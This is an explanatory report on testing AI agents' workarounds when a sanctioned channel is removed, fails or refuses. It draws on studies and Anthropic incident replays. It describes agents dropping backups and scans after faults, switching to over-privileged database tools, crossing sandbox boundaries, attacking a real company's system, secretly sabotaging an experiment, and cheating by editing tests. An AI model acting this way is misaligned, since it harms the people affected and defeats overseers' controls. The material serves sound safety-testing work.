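Hospitals have used expert panels to predict failures since the early 1990s. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the panel lists possible failures and scores each one for severity, probability and how easily somebody would detect it. The panel then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number", which it uses to decide what to fix first. The panel in Koppel and colleagues' barcode study found 13 of the 15 workarounds.

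Other evidence is less favourable. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises a 2009 study in which Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked teams from two hospitals in the same English trust to analyse separately the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team found about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each missed about two-thirds of what the other found. The teams did not agree on the five most important failures, and their risk numbers added up to 1,165 and 4,518.

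In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then checked the teams' lists against incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. The success rate is rough because incident databases capture only a small fraction of what goes wrong. But omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and a discharge agent that leaves a drug off a summary would be making a very similar mistake.

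The teams were better at describing the process. A researcher who shadowed staff for two weeks found the same main steps the teams had mapped. This matches research on clinicians' workarounds, where it is easier to predict where trouble will arise than what form it will take.

Shebl and colleagues also reject multiplying the scores. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the risk number when the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8. An auditor who multiplied scores for steps, closeness, visibility and harm would get a number that looks precise but has the same flaw.

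Panels also take a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes the same researchers' estimate of 96 hours for a typical healthcare FMEA. Shebl and colleagues warn that the results go out of date as procedures and technology change, and an agent's tools can change much more often than a hospital's antibiotics policy.

### Searching by program

A program can search far more combinations than a panel can. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office with 914 tools from 30 services, which allow about 764 million sequences of up to three calls. A language model recorded each tool's preconditions, effects and possible harms, then judged which tools could supply what others required. This left 29,367 links, about 3.5% of all ordered pairs of tools.

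The program picked a kind of harm, started from a tool that could cause it and followed the links backwards at random. The model then turned each path into a scenario with an innocent request from a user. Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios for each of four agents to see whether the agent did any harm. The share that ended in harm ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2, and averaged 19.2%.

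For comparison, Jung and colleagues tested an older method in which the same model proposed chains of tools without a graph. On average, 10.5% of those scenarios ended in harm. Agents used 13.9% of the available tools in them, compared with 41.5% in the graph-based scenarios. Jung and colleagues suspect that a model without a graph favours combinations from its training data. This bias is also a concern for auditors, because a hospital's own systems are unlikely to appear in that data.

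Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They counted a scenario as harmful only if two AI judges agreed it was harmful. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the harm rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

The harmful paths had a median planned length of eight or nine steps, so a search limited to three calls, as in the discharge example, would have missed most of them. Three calls may be enough for a small system with seven tools, but the example uses that limit for convenience, and no evidence supports it.

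A planning program also finds only what the tool records contain. If nobody recorded that a doctor reads appointment titles, the program won't find the workaround of putting a question in one. One remedy is to let the graph rule out calls that cannot work and have a model choose among the rest by scoring them, as *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) recommends for ordinary tasks. Across six settings, the model's scores beat a standard graph-only ranking method by an average of 8.3 points.

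### Asking a model

The easiest method is to give a model the list of tools and ask what it would do if it couldn't reach the doctor. It could list workarounds in minutes and might well include the appointment title. But it would be risky to treat its answer as a forecast of its own behaviour.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared two models' behavior with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using the same rules and prompts in both conditions. The models never broke the rules when they could only write text, but with tools they broke them in up to 85% of cases and found ways around the constraints without anyone encouraging them to. A model that promises to wait for the doctor may therefore behave differently when it has a tool for writing orders.

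*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), whose subtitle calls models' statements about themselves "generic", separates two easily confused methods. In one, researchers show a model a situation and ask it to predict what it would do. In the other, they put the model in an invented situation of the same kind and record what it does. Only the recorded behaviour is evidence of how the agent acts, but an auditor can still use the predictions as hypotheses to check.

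Using a model as the analyst also creates hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes several, including unlogged model calls and a tampered description that steers the analysis. Tampering is a real concern in an agent audit because tool descriptions often come from outside suppliers. The auditor should at least keep the full input and model version with each list the model produces.

The three methods miss different things, so they work best together. A program can search the graph for routes, and a model can suggest unintended uses for a tool. Staff can then correct the list with local knowledge, such as that the on-call doctor checks the order queue every hour but never looks at the calendar. Since the two teams in the antibiotics study agreed on so little, asking two small groups separately and combining their lists would be better than convening one large panel.

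### Whether reach predicts behaviour

The procedure assumes that an auditor can list an agent's workarounds from its goals and what it can reach. In every known incident, the agent used something within its reach, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because no agent can use what it cannot reach. A fairer test is whether an auditor could have put the agent's workaround on a reasonably short list beforehand.

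The Slack token, the colleague's payment card and the shared package store meet that test fairly well. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which the agents, too, could already do more than the testers meant to authorise.

One serious objection is that the substitutes were often missing from the tool inventory, and the invented email needed no special resource. Looking beyond the inventory helps, but it makes the list longer and less certain.

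The other objection is that an agent may see a useful resource and do nothing with it. GitHub Next writes of agents, "Whatever they have access to, they'll use toward their assigned goal." Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found that this claim is often false. They put complete solutions into the environments of three sets of test tasks. In two sets, covering command-line work and software repair, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, which simulated everyday apps, it was a command whose help text said it would return the complete solution.

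The table gives the results for one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. "Used" means the agent at least opened the file or tried the command.

| Tasks | Saw the solution | Used it in a single run | Used it at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 81.2% | 37.1% | 82.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 98.2% | 17.4% | 67.4% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 97.5% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

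Across the models, agents used the solution in only 37% to 50% of single runs on Terminal-Bench, 6% to 17% on SWE-Bench Verified and at most 6.3% on AppWorld. More explicit file names did not help. One name labeled the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first, but agents opened it in only 7% of runs.

To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a model read what they wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case of suspicion. Usually the agents either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing and carried on. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it came across the solution file and asked whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.

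This is strong evidence that agents don't use everything they find. It is weaker evidence about workarounds, because these agents had an ordinary way to attempt each task and could finish many tasks without the solution. A blocked agent has more reason to search its environment. The models also date from 2025, so applying the percentages to current agents would require a new test.

Over ten runs, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once for most tasks in two of the three sets. An agent may therefore ignore a substitute in one run and use it in a later one, so an auditor should not rule it out after a single run.

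Agents with only the basic command tool used the solutions they had found at roughly twice the rate of agents that also had a dedicated file editor, even though agents with the editor completed more tasks. Engländer and colleagues think that a familiar tool encourages an agent to follow its usual routine. If so, shortening the tool list to prevent workarounds might make the agent more inclined to improvise.

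Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, offer a way to describe these gaps. They had models play a game with locked doors. A player can examine doors until all the keys turn up, or combine two kinds of part into a machine that produces keys. The chance of winning is

S = C × R × E + G.

C is the chance that the player gets the right parts, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it wins after building it, and G the chance that it wins without the machine. Similarly, for a workaround to happen, an agent has to come across a substitute, recognise what the substitute could do, and decide to use it. A list of reachable resources covers only the first of these steps.

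In the game, larger models were generally better at collecting parts and at winning with the machine, but they built it less often once they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built fewer machines than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with five models and eight games each, in which models always used the machine once they had built it, but often inefficiently. Depending on the model, 22% to 43% of actions made no progress. Models therefore fail at other points besides recognition, although recognition is where the larger models in the later study did worse. An auditor can't assume that a more capable model will use every substitute on the list.

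The game is very different from a hospital, though. The researchers replaced the names of its parts with random labels so that models could not rely on their training. In a real system, an email program usually has a name like "mail", and any current model can identify its purpose. Models are more likely to miss the use of a hospital's own obscure systems, such as a rota page that happens to list pager numbers.

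No published study appears to have listed an agent's likely workarounds from what it could reach, removed a sanctioned channel, and counted how many of the agent's actual workarounds were on the list. Jung and colleagues come closest, because they produced paths from a graph and then recorded what agents did. But they built each scenario so that harm could happen, sent follow-up messages if it did not, and revised the paths after each round. Their harm rates therefore measure how productive that search was, not what share of an agent's unprompted workarounds a list would have caught.

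## How to test the predictions by taking channels away

An auditor can check a list of predicted workarounds with a *channel-removal test*. The agent attempts a task with a sanctioned channel working, then the same task with that channel missing, failing or rejecting requests, and the auditor records what it does. Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference in behaviour should come from the change to the channel.

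Ordinary agent benchmarks are little use for testing these predictions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists eight well-known benchmarks and points out that none controls the type of fault, how long it lasts, or which other routes stay open.

### Four versions of one task

Take the agent that must scan a report before uploading it. The tester prepares four versions of its task.

| Scanner | What the tester changes | What a careful agent would do |
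|---|---|---|
| Present | Nothing | Scan the report, then upload it |
| Absent | Removes the scanner from the agent's tools | Use another approved scanner, or report that it can't scan |
| Failing | Makes the scanner time out | Try again, then do the same as when the scanner is absent |
| Refusing | Makes the scanner reject the report | Leave the report where it is and tell the user |

The tester can also block the channels for asking permission, reporting a problem and stopping. This makes 13 versions, one with everything working and three for each of the four channels. Some tests should block two things at once. In Anthropic's January incident, the target was unreachable and the abort command failed. A test with only one of those faults might have ended harmlessly.

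*AgentAbstain* shows how to build such comparisons. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in a pair differ in exactly one respect, such as a missing tool. The agent should act in one and hold back in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The other 40.5% is not a workaround rate, because some pairs involve other problems, such as contradictory instructions.

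Each version should run with the permissions the agent will have in real use. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home system where several agents were about to start a two-week trial of a new search tool. The tool had answered correctly when Saxton called it directly, and every agent's instructions named it. But when Saxton started a job on a schedule, as it would normally start, the agent had no permission to use the tool. As instructed, it fell back on the old search tool, and the results looked fine. Without that check, the trial would have compared the old tool with itself.

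A channel-removal test can go wrong in the same way. If the "present" version lacks a permission the channel needs, the channel is missing from all four versions, and the tester will conclude that removing it makes no difference.

The tester should give the agent real permissions, but only to copies of the accounts and records, because the test encourages the agent to do something unapproved. The tester should also check that the barriers work before starting, because Anthropic's four incidents all happened during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

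The tester also has to confirm that the agent tried to use the missing channel. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and introduced one fault into most of them. When the fault was a missing tool, the agent called that tool in only 71% of those trials. Kraishan left the rest out of the analysis, because an agent that never calls the missing tool has shown neither restraint nor a workaround.

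### Judging the route as well as the result

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking a rule, for instance by bypassing authorisation. Most benchmarks give it the same score as a task completed properly.

Corrupt success can be common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect score on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database and the agent's last message. The agent broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). One of the most common violations was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which is rarely harmful, so a tester who counts violations should also record how serious each one is.

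The agent's own account isn't enough to establish what happened. Ma and colleagues looked at the contents of files, the uploads that arrived and the database queries that ran. To decide whether an agent had protected a file before changing it, they checked for an exact copy of the original, whichever tool had made it.

The order of events matters too. *AgentAbstain* describes a failure in which an agent cancels a flight, finds that no suitable replacement exists, and then tells the user it couldn't rebook. Its last message reads like a sensible refusal, but the user no longer has a flight.

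A useful record of each run includes whether the agent met the block, what it did next, which substitute it used, whether the protective condition held, whether anybody had authorised the action, and what the agent told the user. Keeping these facts separate is better than giving the run one mark, because a tester can later apply either the scoring rule of *UniACE* or the stricter one of *AgentAbstain*.

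### When the protective step fails

The best template for a channel-removal test is the main experiment in *The Detour Is the Danger*. Ma and colleagues gave seven models 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as a backup, a scan or an access check. Each model did each kind of task three times under each of three conditions: no fault, a fault at a random step, and a fault in the protective step. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

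| | No fault | Random step failed | Protective step failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Lost protection after the fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Lost protection at any point | 84 (33.5%) | 92 (37.2%) | 123 (49.4%) |

Agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.47%) when the protective step failed, and in 9 of 247 (3.64%) when a random step failed. The first rate is 12.8 percentage points higher than the second, or 4.5 times as high. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 8 to 18 points, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

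The comparison isn't entirely fair because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, agents encountered the fault at different rates in the two conditions. This explains part of the gap, so the ratio of 4.5 doesn't isolate the effect of a failed check compared with any other failure.

Agents lost the protection in a third of the runs without a fault, although every tool worked. In the three conditions, 84, 83 and 82 losses did not follow a fault, which is also about a third of the runs in each. Without the fault-free runs, a tester might have blamed the failed check for all 123 losses in the last column, when only 41 followed it.

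Of the 50 runs in which an agent dropped the protection after a fault, 39 (78%) still completed the task, so a test that measured only completion would have passed those 39.

Behavior varied by model and type of task. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failed protective step. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. When the protective step failed, agents dropped the protection in 22.2% of database runs, 17.9% of uploads and 9.5% of file changes.

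Ma and colleagues then ran four of the models another 1,296 times and varied the fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase, dropping it in 13 and 11 runs. A tester who breaks a channel only once could therefore badly underestimate how often one model drops the protection in a long outage, but be about right for another.

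The wording of the failure message made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when told that the step had failed, 31% when told it was incomplete, and 34% when told its outcome was unknown. In 68 runs, agents planned to go ahead even after a verification tool gave them a genuine negative result. This led Ma and colleagues to propose ARGUS, a system that enforces the conditions from outside the agent.

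Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to a current agent. The experiment covers only part of the channel-removal test, because it made the protective step fail but never removed it or had a person refuse. It is still the most careful version of that part so far.

### Reaching for a more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which substitute an agent chooses after a failure. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that have more authority than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager, which any of the six tools can do. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database.

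In Yang and colleagues' test, the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call would succeed. They counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B.

GPT-5.2 switched in 53 scenarios (9.7%): five times before trying any ordinary tool, 13 times after trying one, and 35 times after trying two. The chance of switching rose more steeply than these counts because fewer runs remained at each stage. At most 539 runs reached the second stage and 526 the third, so the chance rose from 0.9% to at least 2.4% and then to at least 6.7%.

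Yang and colleagues did not test a version in which the tools worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) did so for three small models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, and made an early switch to one in 56.6% when the first calls failed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The failures clearly caused most of these two models' choices of powerful tools. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 12.9% with or without failures, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues did not run the failure-free version on their five larger models, so we don't know how much failure affected those.

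The measured rate also depends heavily on whether the definition counts only early switches. Kimi K2.5 switched early to a powerful tool in only 18.0% of scenarios, but it used one at some point in 87.3%. It usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then gave up on them, although calling any of them again would have worked.

Scoring by completion would have reversed the ranking. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% of scenarios and used a powerful tool in 87.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It would frustrate users during a brief outage, but a company worried about unapproved database changes would much prefer it.

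### Missing tools, and models that could not find a way round

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, removed some of the tools a model needed. Their benchmark, ToolHop-Pro, has 995 questions that each need several tools. They tested models with all the tools present, with some missing, and with some returning random errors. The missing tools do things a model could work out for itself, such as arithmetic. GPT-4o answered 47.7% of questions correctly with all the tools and 37.1% with some missing. When tools were missing, it often called functions it had made up or answered from its own knowledge.

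When a model answers from its own knowledge, it is using a workaround in which it supplies the substitute itself, as with the invented email. ToolHop-Pro scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess would get full marks. The 10.6-point fall measures how much accuracy dropped but doesn't show how many workarounds there were.

The harness affected the result too. When the same model alternated written reasoning with tool calls, removing the tools lowered its score by only 3.8 points. An auditor should therefore test the whole agent the organisation will deploy, not only its model.

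In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), every question has at least two solutions using different functions. The agent searches a library of 4,450 functions, and the environment disables the first suitable one it tries and returns an error message with an instruction to try another. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. For every model, more than half of the failures occurred because the agent's searches never found the right function.

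When the researchers left only useless functions, so that no solution existed, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

These models are from 2024, and their results are best treated as historical. They still show that a low workaround rate can be misleading, because a model that looks for a workaround and can't find one gets the same score as a model that decides against using one. The first model's successor may find one. Testers should check the record for failed attempts and count them separately from decisions to stop.

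### Refusals and tasks with no permitted solution

Refusal is the least studied of the three kinds of block. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which replayed parts of its security incidents with small changes. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company's system for its target. When Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery without changes, the model engaged with the system in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

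Those results suggest that a clear "no" works well on this model and that testers should vary who refuses and how plainly. Other models may respond differently. In a limited set of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after an automated check denied one, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

Anthropic also built simulated tasks with no permitted solution. In the first set, the agent could solve a security exercise only by going outside its stated limits, and Anthropic counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the agent could finish ordinary programming and data work only by crossing the boundary of its isolated environment, and Anthropic counted attempts to do so.

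| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary but took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. Sonnet 4.6 was worst in the security exercises and near the middle in the boundary tests. A company that tests a model on one impossible task can't assume that the result holds for another.

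Anthropic warns against taking the percentages at face value. A second AI ran the simulations and tried to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The percentages are still good evidence that a model can behave this way, and that the newer models do so less often than Mythos 5.

### How many runs are enough

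An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Kraishan compared pairs of fault-free runs and found that both ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a missing tool, the agent reached the state of its fault-free run in 39.9% of trials. The better estimate of the effect of removing the tool is the difference between these rates, 63.3 − 39.9 = 23.4 points. A tester with only one fault-free run for comparison might attribute the mismatches in the other 60.1% of trials entirely to the missing tool, though ordinary variation would account for 36.7 points of that.

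The number of runs also limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose an agent uses no workaround in 300 blocked runs. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately this upper limit, so the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1%. A limit of 1% may be acceptable for a misfiled note but is far too high for a wrong dose.

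The calculation assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs are 12 tasks repeated 25 times each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent runs and raises the limit to roughly 3.3%, so adding new tasks provides more information than repeating old ones.

Small tests can still show that a behaviour exists. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company's agent that objects to an experiment, with 20 runs per model. They counted the runs in which it interfered without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 5 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8. The 95% intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for small samples, are about 11% to 47% and 22% to 61%. These overlap too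 much to rank the two models, as Lynch and colleagues warn. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 14%.

If the true rates for two versions of a task were 16.5% and 3.6%, as in the main experiment by Ma and colleagues, a tester would need about 85 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting smaller differences would take many more runs.

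### Scoring the list of predictions

As in a fair test of Alter's checklists, the auditor should finalize the list before the first run and then calculate two scores. The first is the share of observed kinds of workaround that were on the list, and the second is the share of listed kinds that occurred. Suppose the list has 15 kinds and the agent uses 12, nine of which are on the list. The first score is 9 ÷ 12 = 75% and the second is 9 ÷ 15 = 60%.

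Both scores depend on what counts as one kind of workaround, so the auditor also has to decide that beforehand. For the discharge agent, writing a question in a chart note and writing a guess in one should be separate kinds. If both counted as "misuses a note", a list that left out the dangerous version would still score well.

Somebody who hasn't seen the list should classify what the agent did. Classifying actions consistently is hard. Kraishan had a model sort agents' reactions to faults into three categories and compared its labels with a human's. Their agreement was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when there were only two categories, based on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Two people should therefore label a sample of runs independently before anyone trusts the scores.

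A finite test will probably miss some kinds altogether. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and it works for workarounds too. If many kinds turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. The estimated total is

observed kinds + (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice).

Suppose that of the 12 observed kinds, four occurred once and two occurred twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 16, so about four kinds remain unseen. The list covers 9 of the 16 kinds (56%) if it includes none of the four unseen kinds, and 13 (81%) if it includes all of them.

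The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 14 instead of 16. Both are best treated as minimum estimates, and they apply only to the conditions tested. For example, even thousands of runs with a broken scanner won't show what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

The two scores give the same weight to a workaround seen once and one seen 200 times, so it is also worth reporting what share of all workaround runs the list covered and whether the workarounds ranked as most likely were the most common. Harmful kinds that the list missed should be named individually, because a good average can hide them.

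### How a test can mislead

Small details of the setting can change the result. When Parkinson and colleagues added an irrelevant note about response time to each tool's description, DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of powerful tools rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Results can also differ between research groups. Yang and colleagues reported a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues got 12.9% on the same scenarios, possibly because of differences in settings, tool order or how each group ran the model. An auditor should use the deployed agent's exact tool descriptions and settings, and repeat the test when they change.

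A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In every run of Anthropic's simulated security exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it treated at least part of the situation as fake. The result is hard to interpret because the model was right. It might behave better with real people at stake, or it might mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in one of the incidents. Anthropic notes that messages from supposed humans can reveal a test when they read as though an AI wrote them.

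It isn't safe to assume that suspecting a test always makes models behave better, or always worse. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to mean much. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, and a count of written suspicions would miss that.

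Most tests are much shorter than real work. ToolPrivBench ends after five turns and Kraishan's trials end after 15 tool calls, but the runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target before it came across the real company. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded only that the agent kept trying, failed, and stayed on its permitted target.

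Testing one agent at a time misses what several can do together. An OpenAI agent alone with its own package store would have had nobody to leave a message for, so removing its channels one by one would never have produced the message board. If a deployment will run many agents with shared resources, at least some of the tests should too.

Anthropic tests its models extensively before release but admits that this testing did not anticipate the 2026 incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that both had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. It has since added such exercises and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns, more impossible tasks and groups of agents. It expects that other gaps remain.

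## What to change before deployment

Once a test confirms a workaround, the auditor can recommend five remedies. The table applies each to the discharge agent, which found two doses of a blood thinner in a chart and could not reach the on-call doctor.

| Remedy | What the hospital would change |
|---|---|
| Supply the missing channel | Give the agent a tool that pages the doctor, and a way to hand back an unfinished summary |
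| Narrow the substitute | Stop the agent from drafting orders for blood thinners |
| Attach the protective condition to the action | Make the record system refuse to release a summary until a doctor has chosen the dose |
| Instruct or train the agent | Tell it to report conflicting doses and choose neither |
| Approve the workaround | Make a question in the chart note an official way to ask |

The choice of remedy depends first on whether the protective condition held. If it did, approving the workaround may be enough. Otherwise, approval is not an option, and the auditor will usually need more than one of the other remedies.

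### Supplying the missing channel

A new channel removes the reason for the workaround, so it can also prevent workarounds nobody predicted. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software to repair and broke something in the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. Each model attempted each task with and without a tool that sends a person a request for help and ends the run.

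When only a person could fix the fault, agents had enough evidence of this after seven or eight steps on average. Without the tool, they then made another 39 calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps. With the tool, they made another 17.5 calls on average, and 6.7% of runs hit a limit. The share of runs in which agents had this evidence and still made an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

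Agents without the tool could already end a run and mark their work as unverified. Agents with the tool benefited from either the explicit way to ask for help or the instructions that came with it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a reporting channel and a written policy separately. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with defective checks, some of which rejected correct answers. Gomez counted the runs in which an agent cheated by hard-coding an answer or editing the tests. Each figure in the table comes from 360 runs.

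| | No policy against cheating | Policy against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The policy alone worked better than the channel alone, and the two together worked best. Even the 15.0% figure partly reflects an instruction, because the prompt introducing the channel told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests.

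Agents used the channel in 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. Of their 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the defect, so someone could repair it.

Nine problems are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere, and the models differed a lot. With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and the other two were both Gemini models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. The earlier *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that an option to abort cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. An auditor should therefore check that the agent uses the new channel.

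A reminder can help a model that ignores the channel. Chen and colleagues added a program to Qwen's harness that detected certain combinations of errors, such as a denied edit followed by a refused change of permissions. The program then prompted the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request form. The agent made requests in 42.5% of the runs that needed them, up from 16.3%. A script repaired the fault after each accepted request, and the agent completed 21.8% of these tasks, up from 7.6%.

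An AI judge rated 74.1% of the requests as detailed enough to act on. In most of the others, the agent named the fault but left out what it had already done or checked. A page from the discharge agent should therefore include both doses, where each appears in the chart, and which parts of the summary are finished.

### Whether anyone answers, and how well

Neither trial tested how an agent behaves while it waits for a busy person. In a hospital, the doctor may be with another patient when the page arrives.

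*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats requests for help as a queue. Suppose one doctor can answer μ questions an hour and λ arrive. Under the usual assumptions about random arrivals and answering times, the average wait before the doctor starts on a question is

λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)].

If the doctor can answer 10 requests an hour and 4 arrive, the average wait is 4 ÷ (10 × 6) hours, or 4 minutes. If 9 arrive, it is 9 ÷ (10 × 1) hours, or 54 minutes. The chance of waiting more than half an hour rises from about 2% to 55%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the doctor has no other work. Adding a second agent to the same doctor's queue could make a good channel useless.

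*SARC* requires the system to deny an action if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) holds that a harness should never answer on a person's behalf, and mentions sending a single reminder as one way to handle a long wait. The hospital can satisfy both by keeping the summary blocked and telling the agent that nobody has answered, not that the doctor refused. Each request also needs its own identifier, so that an answer about one patient cannot approve another patient's dose.

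Some systems proceed with a default instead. In an example from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a support agent asks which of a customer's orders to cancel and uses a preset answer if no reply arrives in time. That may be tolerable for an order the customer can place again, but a default dose of the blood thinner would still be a guess.

People who answer permission requests quickly may also answer them carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These rates are too low to dismiss, even though Anthropic was making the case for its own automated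 check and the testers were not working on their own projects.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. People may look harder at a few substantial questions than at a stream of small ones. The doctor should therefore have to select one of the two doses instead of clicking an "approve" button, which is easy to click without thinking.

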